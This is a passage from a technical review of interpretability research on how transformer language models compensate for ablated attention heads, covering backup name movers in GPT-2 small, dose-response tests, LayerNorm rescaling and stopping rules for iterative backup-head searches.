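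Much of that success comes from layer depth. Within layers 9 to 11, co-activation's score falls to 0.776, while growth still scores 0.909. Attention to the correct name also drops, from 0.96 to 0.788. The top eight heads by co-activation have a knockout distance of 1.79, worse than random heads, even though freezing them causes a drop of 1.97.

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) uses co-activation to propose groups of heads and ablation to test them. For each input, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on any position and marked whether it was above or below that head's median. A statistical model then sorted the heads into clusters based on which ones tended to be high together. Xu zeroed one cluster at a time and compared the damage with that from zeroing each of five random sets of the same size.

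The clusters passed all four tests on two ordinary language models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, though one pass was weak. The clearest case was in OLMo, where removing a group of ten early heads cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%, whereas removing random heads slightly improved the model's loss (its average prediction error).

A fifth test, on OLMoE, failed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network. Xu found a cluster of 22 heads in it that was statistically much stronger than chance, but removing the cluster improved the model's loss, so heads can evidently fire together without doing anything useful together.

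In one pass, removing nine heads from Pythia lowered the correct word's logit by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as self-repair, with later parts of the model reconstructing what was lost. A simpler possibility is that removing the heads lowered the logits of most of the vocabulary together. Loss depends on the correct word's logit relative to the others, so it would hardly change if the competing logits fell by nearly as much, even without any compensation. The heads did affect the model's predictions, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

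Xu's check removes a cluster from the intact model, where dormant backups have little effect, so a cluster of backups could easily fail it. To use the check, a backup search would have to remove the primary heads first, which would make the procedure another form of joint ablation.

### Other mechanisms and other models

No comparable list of backups exists for other behaviours, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to create a reference for comparison. They removed a set of primary heads, froze each remaining head in turn at its output from the intact model, and recorded how much repair was lost. They tested four kinds of primary head, with three prompt templates for each, and used different prompts for the growth scores and the repair measurements.

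The agreement was weak. The average rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 means two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Primary heads removed | Rank correlation between growth and repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.20 |
| Induction heads | 0.19 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.07 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.03 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 0.05 to 0.20. The relationship is probably real, but growth is a very poor predictor of how much repair a typical head carries.

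The test is harsh. After the name movers are ablated, 118 of the 141 candidates are in layers too early to respond, so their true repair is zero and their order is arbitrary. Even a perfect score could reach a rank correlation of only about 0.64. Growth also ignores direction, so a head whose response worsens the damage can have high growth and negative repair. The target itself may be unstable, since Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly between prompts. A score can be useful for picking out a few strong backups, as growth is for the name movers, and still order the rest badly.

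The last test again used the eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, which had to continue repeated random sequences. The researchers removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by each method, then measured how well each model predicted the second copy. The table shows the total fall in log-probability divided by the fall when the ten extra heads were chosen at random. "Next induction heads" are the ten ranked just below the first four.

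| Model | Growth | Single ablation | GradDrop | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
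| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Growth beats random heads in every model, but it beats single ablation in only five of the eight, and in one of those five the margin is almost zero. Taking the next induction heads does better than growth in three models. Growth averages 6.70 across the six model families, and GradDrop averages 6.86. Qwen raises both averages considerably, and without it growth's average falls to 3.55.

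These figures also measure only damage, which was a poor indicator of whether heads were backups on the Mary-and-John task. Ablating GradDrop's heads did the most damage there, but those heads overlapped least with the documented backups. The heads Growth selects in Llama or GPT-Neo may be real backups whose removal does less damage than removing the heads other methods choose, or Growth may be the weaker method in those models. Distinguishing these possibilities would require freezing or knockout comparisons like those in GPT-2 small, and the knockout comparison requires a list of known backups.

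## Partial ablation and whether backups switch on

Ablating the primary heads may switch on a backup head that was dormant, as the word "backup" suggests. Alternatively, the head may have been responding to a signal from earlier heads all along, and ablation only pushes that signal to a value at which the response is easy to see.

Suppose one backup head switches on only after nearly all of the primary head's output is gone, while another writes more in proportion to the loss. A full ablation can't distinguish them, because it adds only one measurement to the one from the intact model.

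| Share of the primary's output removed | Switching backup writes | Proportional backup writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If backup heads switch on one after another, tiers are stages in the model's response to damage. But if they all respond in proportion to the same signal, the first ablation already affects each one, and the search's threshold determines its tier.

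### Weakening the name movers by degrees

Gong and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the three name movers by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. At each multiplier, they measured the average conditional effect of the eight documented backups and the size of the backups' outputs relative to the intact model.

| Share removed | Margin | Size of backups' output | Conditional effect, backups | Conditional effect, random heads |
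|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups' conditional effect stays within 0.001 of a straight line between its endpoints. It starts at 45% of its final value, so these heads are not dormant on average.

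The margin does not fall in quite a straight line. Removing the first quarter of the name movers' output lowers it by 0.081, and removing the last quarter lowers it by 0.041. The name movers directly supply about 2.5 of the margin, or about 0.63 for each quarter of their output, so the rest of the model makes up roughly 87% of the first quarter and 93% of the last. If the compensating heads had switched on only when the name movers were nearly gone, the margin would have fallen steeply and then recovered.

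These figures are evidence against a single switch shared by all the backups, but they are averages over eight heads and many sentences. If each backup switched on abruptly, at a different ablation strength on each sentence, the average could still form a straight line. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 also lower the average, because they come too early in the model for the ablation to change their output. If the average output of all eight grew by 15%, the output of the other six must have grown by about 20%. A stricter test would trace the curve for one head on one sentence.

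### From a clean signal to an inverted one

Ahmad and colleagues extended the scale past the point where the signal disappears. In their main experiment, four models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) judged statements true or false. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

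Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the activation to

m + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

At each dose, the researchers measured what later units contributed to the verdict. A unit here is a single neuron or a small part of an MLP or attention head. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, in the same dosed model, and recorded the drop in the margin. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

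contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for a unit with a negative slope, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A relay has a positive slope, so it contributes less as the signal weakens.

One neuron in layer 23 of Llama has a baseline of −0.011 on true statements and a slope of −0.032. On the line, its contribution changes at a constant rate, from −0.043 in the intact model to −0.011 at the midpoint and +0.021 after full inversion. Someone who compared only the two ends would see the contribution change from counting against the right answer to counting toward it, and might conclude that the damage had switched the neuron on as a backup.

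Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 fit the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The ratio doesn't carry over to models in general, because the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The figure of 68 is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it appears, since a unit qualified if its slope differed reliably from zero, which can also happen when the relationship is curved.

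To test how straight the responses are, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line for each unit at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines were typically off by 9% of a unit's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved formula predicted the same points much better, so the responses do bend. Beyond full inversion, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines.

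The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so the results at those doses show that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. The results are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they don't answer the objection about scattered switches. Ahmad and colleagues say that nothing in their work rules out "genuine gating", meaning a unit that has almost no response in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

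### The Mary-and-John heads on the same scale

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names trade places. They ablated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together by varying amounts and left 10.0 intact. Ten of the heads they tested are late enough in the model to be affected by this ablation. They counted a head as following the law if its slope was reliable and any curvature was smaller than the slope.

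| Head | Class | Slope | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, but not one of the documented eight | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
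| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Four of them (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) are among the six documented backup name movers that could have responded. Head 11.6 is one of the two undocumented heads that Gong and colleagues found when searching for dormant name movers.

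"Counterweight" is a slightly misleading name for a backup, because a head can support "Mary" at every dose and still have a negative slope if its support grows as the name movers' signal weakens.

The weights provide some evidence that these responses exist before any ablation. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope rises with the alignment between what the name movers write and the weights that determine where the later head attends (rank correlation 0.82). Alignment with the weights that determine what the later head carries over shows no such relationship.

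Head 11.10 is the most informative exception. Its response fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues also held 10.7 at its value from the opposite sentence, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been masking most of 11.10's reaction to the name movers. In a search by repeated ablation, a head like 11.10 could look unimportant in one round and much more important in the next, even though neither it nor the head masking it had switched on.

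The list of seven depends on how the researchers choose the reference value when measuring a head. With the convention from the true-or-false experiment, all ten slopes are reliable, though the lines predict the held-out doses less accurately. Ten heads in one small model are enough to test the law, but not to show how widely it applies.

### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

The slope of head 10.7 is seven times the next largest. *Copy Suppression* explains why such a strong response doesn't require a switch. Head 10.7 works in three steps:

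1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that earlier appearance.
3. It lowers the token's score.

This mechanism is the head's main function in ordinary text, where it corrects overconfident copying. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

In the Mary-and-John task, removing the name movers therefore leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress. To check this, the researchers gave the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, the output that the earlier name movers produce for unrelated names. The two heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with gaps of 0.08 and 0.0006 respectively.

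The same study measured how much each later component's direct contribution rose after the name movers were disabled. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. If that share also held in Gong and colleagues' knockout, these two heads would supply about three quarters of the compensation from outside the eight named backups.

A search can avoid reporting head 10.7 as a new tier by checking the sign of each head's contribution to the answer in the intact model. If the contribution is negative, the head is probably suppressing the answer less after ablation rather than acting as a backup.

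### What the backups may be responding to

Copying heads such as 10.6 are harder to explain. In an early test, *Copy Suppression* added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the signal that determines where a later head attends. The negative heads attended more and more to "Mary", even when only the part of the output that represents the name was added. Backup heads should have attended to it less and less, but they showed no such trend when only the name part was added. Removing the name part from their input also made little difference to most of them. Something else in the name movers' output seems to keep the backup heads from attending to "Mary".

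Rushing and Nanda speculate that an early component marks a name as needing to be copied. The first head able to copy it would do so and write a signal that the copying is done, so later heads with the same ability would not copy it again. If that first head is missing, the signal would be absent when a later head reads the residual stream, so that head would copy the name.

They offer several observations in support. The backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, and they begin copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads in GPT-2 medium write less when their own output is added to their input, and the reduction is proportional to the amount added, as expected if the output included a "done" signal. However, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired this way.

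The dose experiment would miss a backup that switches on only when a "done" signal from the name movers disappears. Whether the name movers write "Mary", "John" or a mixture of the two, they have still copied a name, so any signal common to both sentences would stay in place at every dose. Zero ablation removes that signal, so the backup would respond to the knockout despite showing no change across doses.

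Head 10.6 shows roughly this pattern. Its direct contribution triples after the three name movers are zeroed, yet its slope on the dose scale is barely distinguishable from zero. The loss of 10.0 can't explain the difference, because 10.0 and 10.6 are in the same layer. The difference may instead arise because Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects rather than direct contributions, and heads in layer 11 may offset what 10.6 adds. The slope also became reliable under their other convention.

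A backup could respond gradually even to a "done" signal. The partial removals weaken this signal along with everything else in the name movers' output, and the average backup responds smoothly. The evidence therefore favors a gradual response for most documented backups, but it is still unclear whether 10.6 and 10.1 respond gradually or switch on.

### LayerNorm and erasure neurons

Some compensation involves no other attention head. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. If r is the old scale divided by the new one, the correct token's logit changes by

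(r − 1) × old logit + r × change in the head's direct contribution,

provided that no other component reacts. Take a head that supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15, and let r be 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared because of a 2% change in scale.

The effect on a margin is usually smaller, because the two names' logits grow together. With a margin of 2.57, the same rescaling adds only 0.05.

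Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's lost direct contribution, averaged over many layers, but they treat the figure as rough. They average per-token percentages after clipping each to between 0 and 100. This counts cases where rescaling made things worse as zero, which may raise the average.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The two results don't conflict, because their intervention replaces one signal with another instead of deleting it, so the residual stream doesn't necessarily shrink. They recommend keeping LayerNorm's scale fixed in experiments that do delete something.

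In Gong and colleagues' test, that control raised the recovery of the documented backups from 0.941 to 0.983. Also fixing the average that LayerNorm subtracts gave a recovery of 0.978. Rescaling accounts for at most a fifth of the backups' growth.

Rescaling may increase as a repeated search ablates more heads. A head that was already active could then pass the threshold in a late round even though its output has not changed.

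Individual MLP neurons can also compensate. Rushing and Nanda describe erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net effect is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Copy suppression works the same way on a larger scale.

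A few neurons often provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the researchers ablated one late head and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron in the last layer compensated for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

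Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for erasure neurons comparable to the 30% for LayerNorm, because they decided that small changes to the experiment could alter the figure too much. Many other neurons also make small changes that largely cancel out. In the name-mover knockout, the net contribution of everything other than attention heads hardly changed, so erasure neurons probably matter little to the Mary-and-John margin overall.

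A search restricted to heads never removes these neurons, but they can still make a head look better backed up than it is.

### Layers that correct the layer before

This kind of opposition is routine in many newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 tokens of text to measure the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

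The researchers then varied how much of a layer's output reached the next layer, from none to double the usual amount. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with that amount. When they removed the output entirely, the similarity turned positive, and the next layer wrote some of what was missing.

The intermediate points show that the layer was already responding, although the last result alone would suggest that it had switched on as a backup. These points are also relevant to the averaging problem, because the researchers plotted individual tokens, chosen at random, and still saw nearly straight lines. However, these results are for whole layers, and single heads inside them might behave differently. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the extreme settings put the model in states it would never normally reach, where other kinds of self-repair may contribute.

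GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern can't account for the backup name movers. It could affect searches in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, where Gong and colleagues ran some of their tests. MLPs seem to make most of the corrections. When the next layer's MLP cancels a head's output, ablating the head changes little, and a researcher may look for a backup head that doesn't exist.

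Phi was the other model family without the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain both absences. If so, the models with the strongest routine correction would be those trained without dropout, which fits poorly with the idea that dropout teaches models to compensate for missing parts.

### How the replacement value changes the result

Zero, mean and resample ablation all aim to remove a head's signal, but on Ahmad and colleagues' scale they can land in very different places. Replacing an activation with a value v amounts to a dose of

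λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

Suppose a primary component has an activation of 3 on one sentence and 1 on its partner, so the midpoint is 2. A backup has a slope of −0.1, and the search adds any head whose contribution rises by at least 0.15. If the backup's response were linear at every dose, it would be as follows.

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Rise in the backup's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 0.3 |
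| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Resample, same kind of sentence | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample, opposite kind | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The backup head counts as part of the new tier under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Under resampling, the result depends on which sentence the researcher draws.

Mean ablation is neutral only on average. The typical dose for name movers 9.6 and 9.9 was close to 0, but mean ablation fell outside the range between a clean and an inverted signal on 40% of sentence pairs for 9.6 and 8% for 9.9. Some of the variation in self-repair between prompts may therefore come from differences in ablation strength.

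The replacement also affects LayerNorm. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of a small model and examined the tokens where it contributed most. LayerNorm's rescaling amplified the remaining signals on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting it. They advise against zero ablation for this reason and suggest holding LayerNorm fixed or using path patching.

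In their test against the documented backups, Gong and colleagues compared four replacements for the head's activations. The fourth used random values with the same mean and spread as the real activations.

| Replacement | Recovery by growth | Recovery by single ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.941 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.974 | 0.753 |
| Resample | 0.961 | 0.691 |
| Random values | 0.963 | 0.699 |

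Growth is much less sensitive to the choice of replacement than single ablation is, probably because subtracting a head's intact effect cancels some of the harm the replacement itself does. However, the scores summarise a ranking of 141 heads, and they can stay nearly constant while the heads just above and below a threshold trade places. Since the loop acts on those heads, it would be safer to run each round with two replacements and add only the heads that pass under both.

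## How many tiers appear and when to stop

Published work on GPT-2 small covers one complete round of discovery. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, measured the remaining heads and listed eight backups. Nobody appears to have published a study that removes those eight as well and measures every remaining head again. The number of tiers is therefore unknown, even for the most closely studied behaviour. However, Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads together, and their results suggest that other parts of the model then compensate for the backups.

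### What is left after removing eleven heads

For each group of heads, the table compares the drop in the margin from removing the whole group at once to the sum of the drops from removing each head individually.

| Heads removed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all the heads in one group lowers the margin by slightly less than the sum of their individual effects, but ablating both groups together lowers it by almost twice the sum. With both groups ablated, GPT-2 small still has a margin of 1.27, about half of the original 2.57, and ranks the correct name higher in 71% of sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

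Gong and colleagues don't measure what supplies the remaining 1.27, but the direct contributions they report for the first knockout give a partial answer. Subtracting the eleven heads' contributions from the margin leaves the contribution of everything else in the model.

| Heads removed | Name movers write | Eight backups write | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.52 | 0.57 | −0.51 | 2.57 |
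| Three name movers | 0 | 1.68 | 0.61 | 2.29 |
| All eleven | 0 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Knocking out the backups reduced the margin from 2.29 to 1.27. It would have fallen to 0.61 if nothing else had changed in response, so the rest of the model made up 0.66 of the 1.68 that the backups had been writing, or about 39%. After the first knockout, the model had made up about 89% of what the name movers wrote. So there seems to be a second, much weaker wave of compensation. LayerNorm alone is unlikely to explain it, because it would have to double everything that remained.

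All eleven heads are in layers 9 to 11, so only 17 of the remaining heads come late enough to change their output in response. The MLPs in those three layers can respond too, but their net contribution hardly changed in the first knockout. Heads are therefore the likelier source of any further compensation, though the second knockout could be different. The two negative name movers may be able to compensate little further, because after the first knockout head 10.7 was already supporting the answer and 11.10 was opposing it less.

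The 17 also include heads 11.1 and 11.6, the two undocumented ones among the five dormant name movers. If a second round selected them, they would count as second-tier backups, although they probably belong with the original eight.

The average margin also hides large differences between sentences. If the margins followed a bell curve, a mean of 1.27 and an accuracy of 71% would imply a standard deviation of about 2.2. The model may depend entirely on the eleven heads for some sentences and hardly need them for others. A backup that works for only some names could easily be missed in the average, so a second scan should also check individual sentences.

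### Removing the name movers one at a time

Gong and colleagues also removed the three name movers in sequence, starting with the one that does the most damage when removed alone. After each removal, they measured the average conditional effect of three sets of eight heads: the documented backups, the top eight by growth and a random set.

| Name movers removed | Size of documented backups' output | Effect, documented backups | Effect, top eight by growth | Effect, random heads |
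|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1.031 | 0.059 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.082 | 0.083 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 1.150 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.009 |

The documented backups' effect more than doubles, with no sudden jump when the last name mover is removed. This fits their nearly linear response when the researchers weakened all three name movers together. The effect of the top eight heads by growth rises much less, by 0.024, which is about as large as the variation between sets of sentences, so several of these heads must have mattered to the answer from the start.

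The boundary between tiers is hard to place when heads respond gradually. A head first detected in the second round may have started responding when the first name mover was removed, but crossed the threshold only after the backups were removed too. Recording every head's score in every round would let the researcher see which removal raised each score most.

### How many tiers GPT-2 small has room for

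A second scan would take about three seconds at the speed Gong and colleagues measured, but they report no such run.

One of their tests removed the name movers along with the heads ranked 9th to 16th by growth, and accuracy fell to 55%. This was not a second round of the search, because they had ranked those heads with the top eight still in place. The test therefore doesn't show which further backups would appear if the top eight were removed.

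The order of the layers limits how long a chain of replacements can be, because a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. The earliest name movers are in layer 9, so any head that responds to their loss is in layer 10 or 11. A head that responds to the loss of a layer 10 backup must be in layer 11, and no attention heads come after that. GPT-2 small therefore has room for at most two successive tiers of heads that take over by changing their output. (Removing the documented eight would allow a third, because the list includes 9.0 and 9.7, and heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of those two.)

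This limit doesn't apply to tiers based on conditional effects, since a head can become more important while its output stays the same. It is also very loose for deeper models such as the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-2 small, the only model with a published list of individual backups, is poorly suited to finding a long sequence of tiers.

### Longer removals in other models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed many more heads on the same name-completion task. They picked out retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name or help detect the repeated one, ranked them by direct contribution in the intact model, and zeroed them in that order. The experiment shows whether compensation runs out, but it did not search for new backups because the ranking stayed fixed.

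For each removal, they split the result as follows:

drop in margin = direct contribution removed − release − backup response − normalisation

Release is the amount by which copy-suppression heads, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, subtract less than before. The backup response is the net change in what all other remaining heads and MLPs write. Normalisation is the effect of the final LayerNorm.

In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed the first ten retrieval heads one at a time. As they removed more heads, the backup response grew, and the suppression left to release fell from about 1.1, a quarter of the intact margin, to almost zero by the tenth removal.

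Release is limited because a head that stops subtracting can restore only what it had been subtracting, unless, like 10.7, it starts to support the answer. In a repeated search, losses could grow from round to round because no suppression is left to release, even while the backups are still increasing their output. Rising losses would then be unreliable evidence that the search has reached the last tier.

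GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, showed the same two sources of compensation. With ten heads removed, the model made up 0.97 of the lost contribution. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this, release 0.32, and normalisation the rest. From twenty heads onwards, the backup response was at least twice as large as release. In the largest removals shown, the removed heads had originally contributed more than the intact model's entire margin, yet the average margin after removal was still positive.

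Compensation evidently continues when well over ten heads are ablated, but this doesn't show how many tiers there are. Retrieval heads further down the ranking count towards the backup response until they are ablated themselves. Without measuring every head again after each ablation, we can't tell whether further ablations brought in new heads or increased the contribution of the same ones.

In another experiment, the same researchers removed the retrieval heads' output from the input to selected backup heads only, leaving it in place for the rest of the model. The backups hardly responded, and some slightly reduced their contribution. So they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the model rather than directly to the missing output. This complicates the idea of a chain, because a head that looks like a direct replacement for a primary head may be responding to a component in between.

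Larger models also compensated less. After losing 0.5 of direct contribution, Pythia-410M made up about 0.55, slightly more than it lost, while Pythia-12B made up about 0.12. If this pattern holds for other tasks, later tiers may preserve less of the margin in large models than results from GPT-2 small suggest.

### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues came close to a repeated search. Their project began as an automated ablation study, and they started to study how the model changed under repeated ablations, but in their published experiments they removed one layer at a time.

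"The Hydra Effect" tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, it replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the model's original top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Compensation was strongest across the middle layers, where it offset about 70% of the loss.

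A next step would be to ablate layers 18 and 20 together and see whether a third attention layer takes over. McGrath and colleagues say multiple ablations are also needed because removing both layers could show whether layer 20 replaces only layer 18's effect on the answer or also supplies information that later layers would have read from layer 18.

Compensation came mostly from attention in earlier layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that reduced the top answer's score less than usual. A search restricted to heads might therefore find no backups for a late layer and stop, even though the model was compensating for most of the damage.

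The model's developers trained it without any form of dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

### Several circuits for one task

The idea of tiers assumes that primary heads carry the behaviour and backups take over when those fail. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who classified AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They argue that a model can contain several circuits for the same task, all active in normal operation, so redundancy can exist before any ablation.

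They searched GPT-2 for sets of edges that can do a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the Mary-and-John task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, and they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. In a series of 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

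These results are strong evidence that searches for a small working circuit do not always converge on the same one. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the researchers tested each circuit with about 96% of the model's edges disabled. A component might perform the task only because so much else is missing. Accuracy is also a lenient measure, since a circuit can be fully accurate even if it scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one.

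In the more informative reverse test, Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges and kept the rest. Accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit could take over in the full model, it should have preserved the behaviour. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or other parts of the model interfere. Either way, someone who removed the whole first circuit would find the behaviour gone and see no sign of a backup.

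The smallest circuit found has only three edges and reaches 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, then to the output. The head receives only the information it copies, so it probably attends evenly to every position and suppresses every name. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, this alone would favour "Mary". In the intact model, 10.7 does nearly the opposite, attending mainly to "Mary" and lowering its score, so the circuit may not reflect how the model normally produces the answer.

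Removing these three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52%. When the researchers searched again without allowing the three edges, no circuit for the full task exceeded 80%. But when they split the sentences by which name comes first, they found working circuits for each half that avoided all three edges. The number of tiers may likewise depend on how broadly a researcher defines the behaviour, because a head could be a backup for one word order but not the other.

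Their work also raises the problem that a search starting from a different set of heads might produce different tiers. Independent evidence does at least support placing the name movers first, since in the intact model they write more than four times as much towards the answer as all eight backups together.

### Four stopping rules

The loop must end because GPT-2 small starts with 141 candidates and each round removes at least one. But running out of heads doesn't show how many of them were backups, so a researcher needs another reason to stop. The table shows four possible stopping rules applied to the model after all eleven heads are removed.

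| Stop when… | Evidence after eleven removals | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour has gone | Margin 1.27, accuracy 71% | Go on |
| No remaining head grows more than it would after a random removal | No published scan | Unknown |
| The known circuit and the model respond alike to knockouts | The model keeps more of its margin | Go on |
| Damage to unrelated text passes a limit | KL divergence of 0.09, against 0.24 with random heads in place of the backups | Go on |

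Stopping when the behaviour disappears requires a definition of "disappears". A researcher who set the limit at 75% accuracy would stop here, with half of the margin still in place. The behaviour can also disappear because the ablation damages the model more broadly. Removing the name movers with the heads ranked 9th to 16th brought accuracy close to chance, but it also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.86, more than nine times the figure for removing the documented eleven. Removing the heads selected by GradDrop pushed accuracy far below chance, so 50% isn't a true floor. If MLPs supply the rest of the answer, removing heads might never bring accuracy to the floor without destroying something the MLPs depend on.

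The growth rule matches the purpose of the search most closely, but its threshold needs care because 133 heads remain. If 5% of irrelevant heads would pass by chance, about seven would do so in every round, and the loop would continue on noise and add irrelevant heads to the removed set. A safer test compares the largest growth in the real scan with the largest growth after removing random sets of heads that do similar damage. Heads 11.1 and 11.6 give reason to expect at least one more productive round, but only running the scan can show whether there is one.

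This rule can also stop the search too early when backup heads compensate for one another. In one of Ye's sorting models, an extreme case, removing the apparently dispensable heads one at a time raised accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but removing them all together reduced it from 73% to zero. A search that tested only single heads would have found none worth adding.

The third rule is to compare the isolated circuit with the full model. The margin of Wang and colleagues' circuit fell from 2.62 to 0.81 after they removed nine of the eleven heads. The full model started from a similar margin and still had 1.27 with all eleven removed. The two experiments used different sentences and replacement values, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its existence suggests that heads outside the circuit are helping. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because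 a circuit can match the model on the knockouts that someone happened to try and fail on others. The comparison also cannot detect compensation by MLPs, because both the circuit and the model keep all of them.

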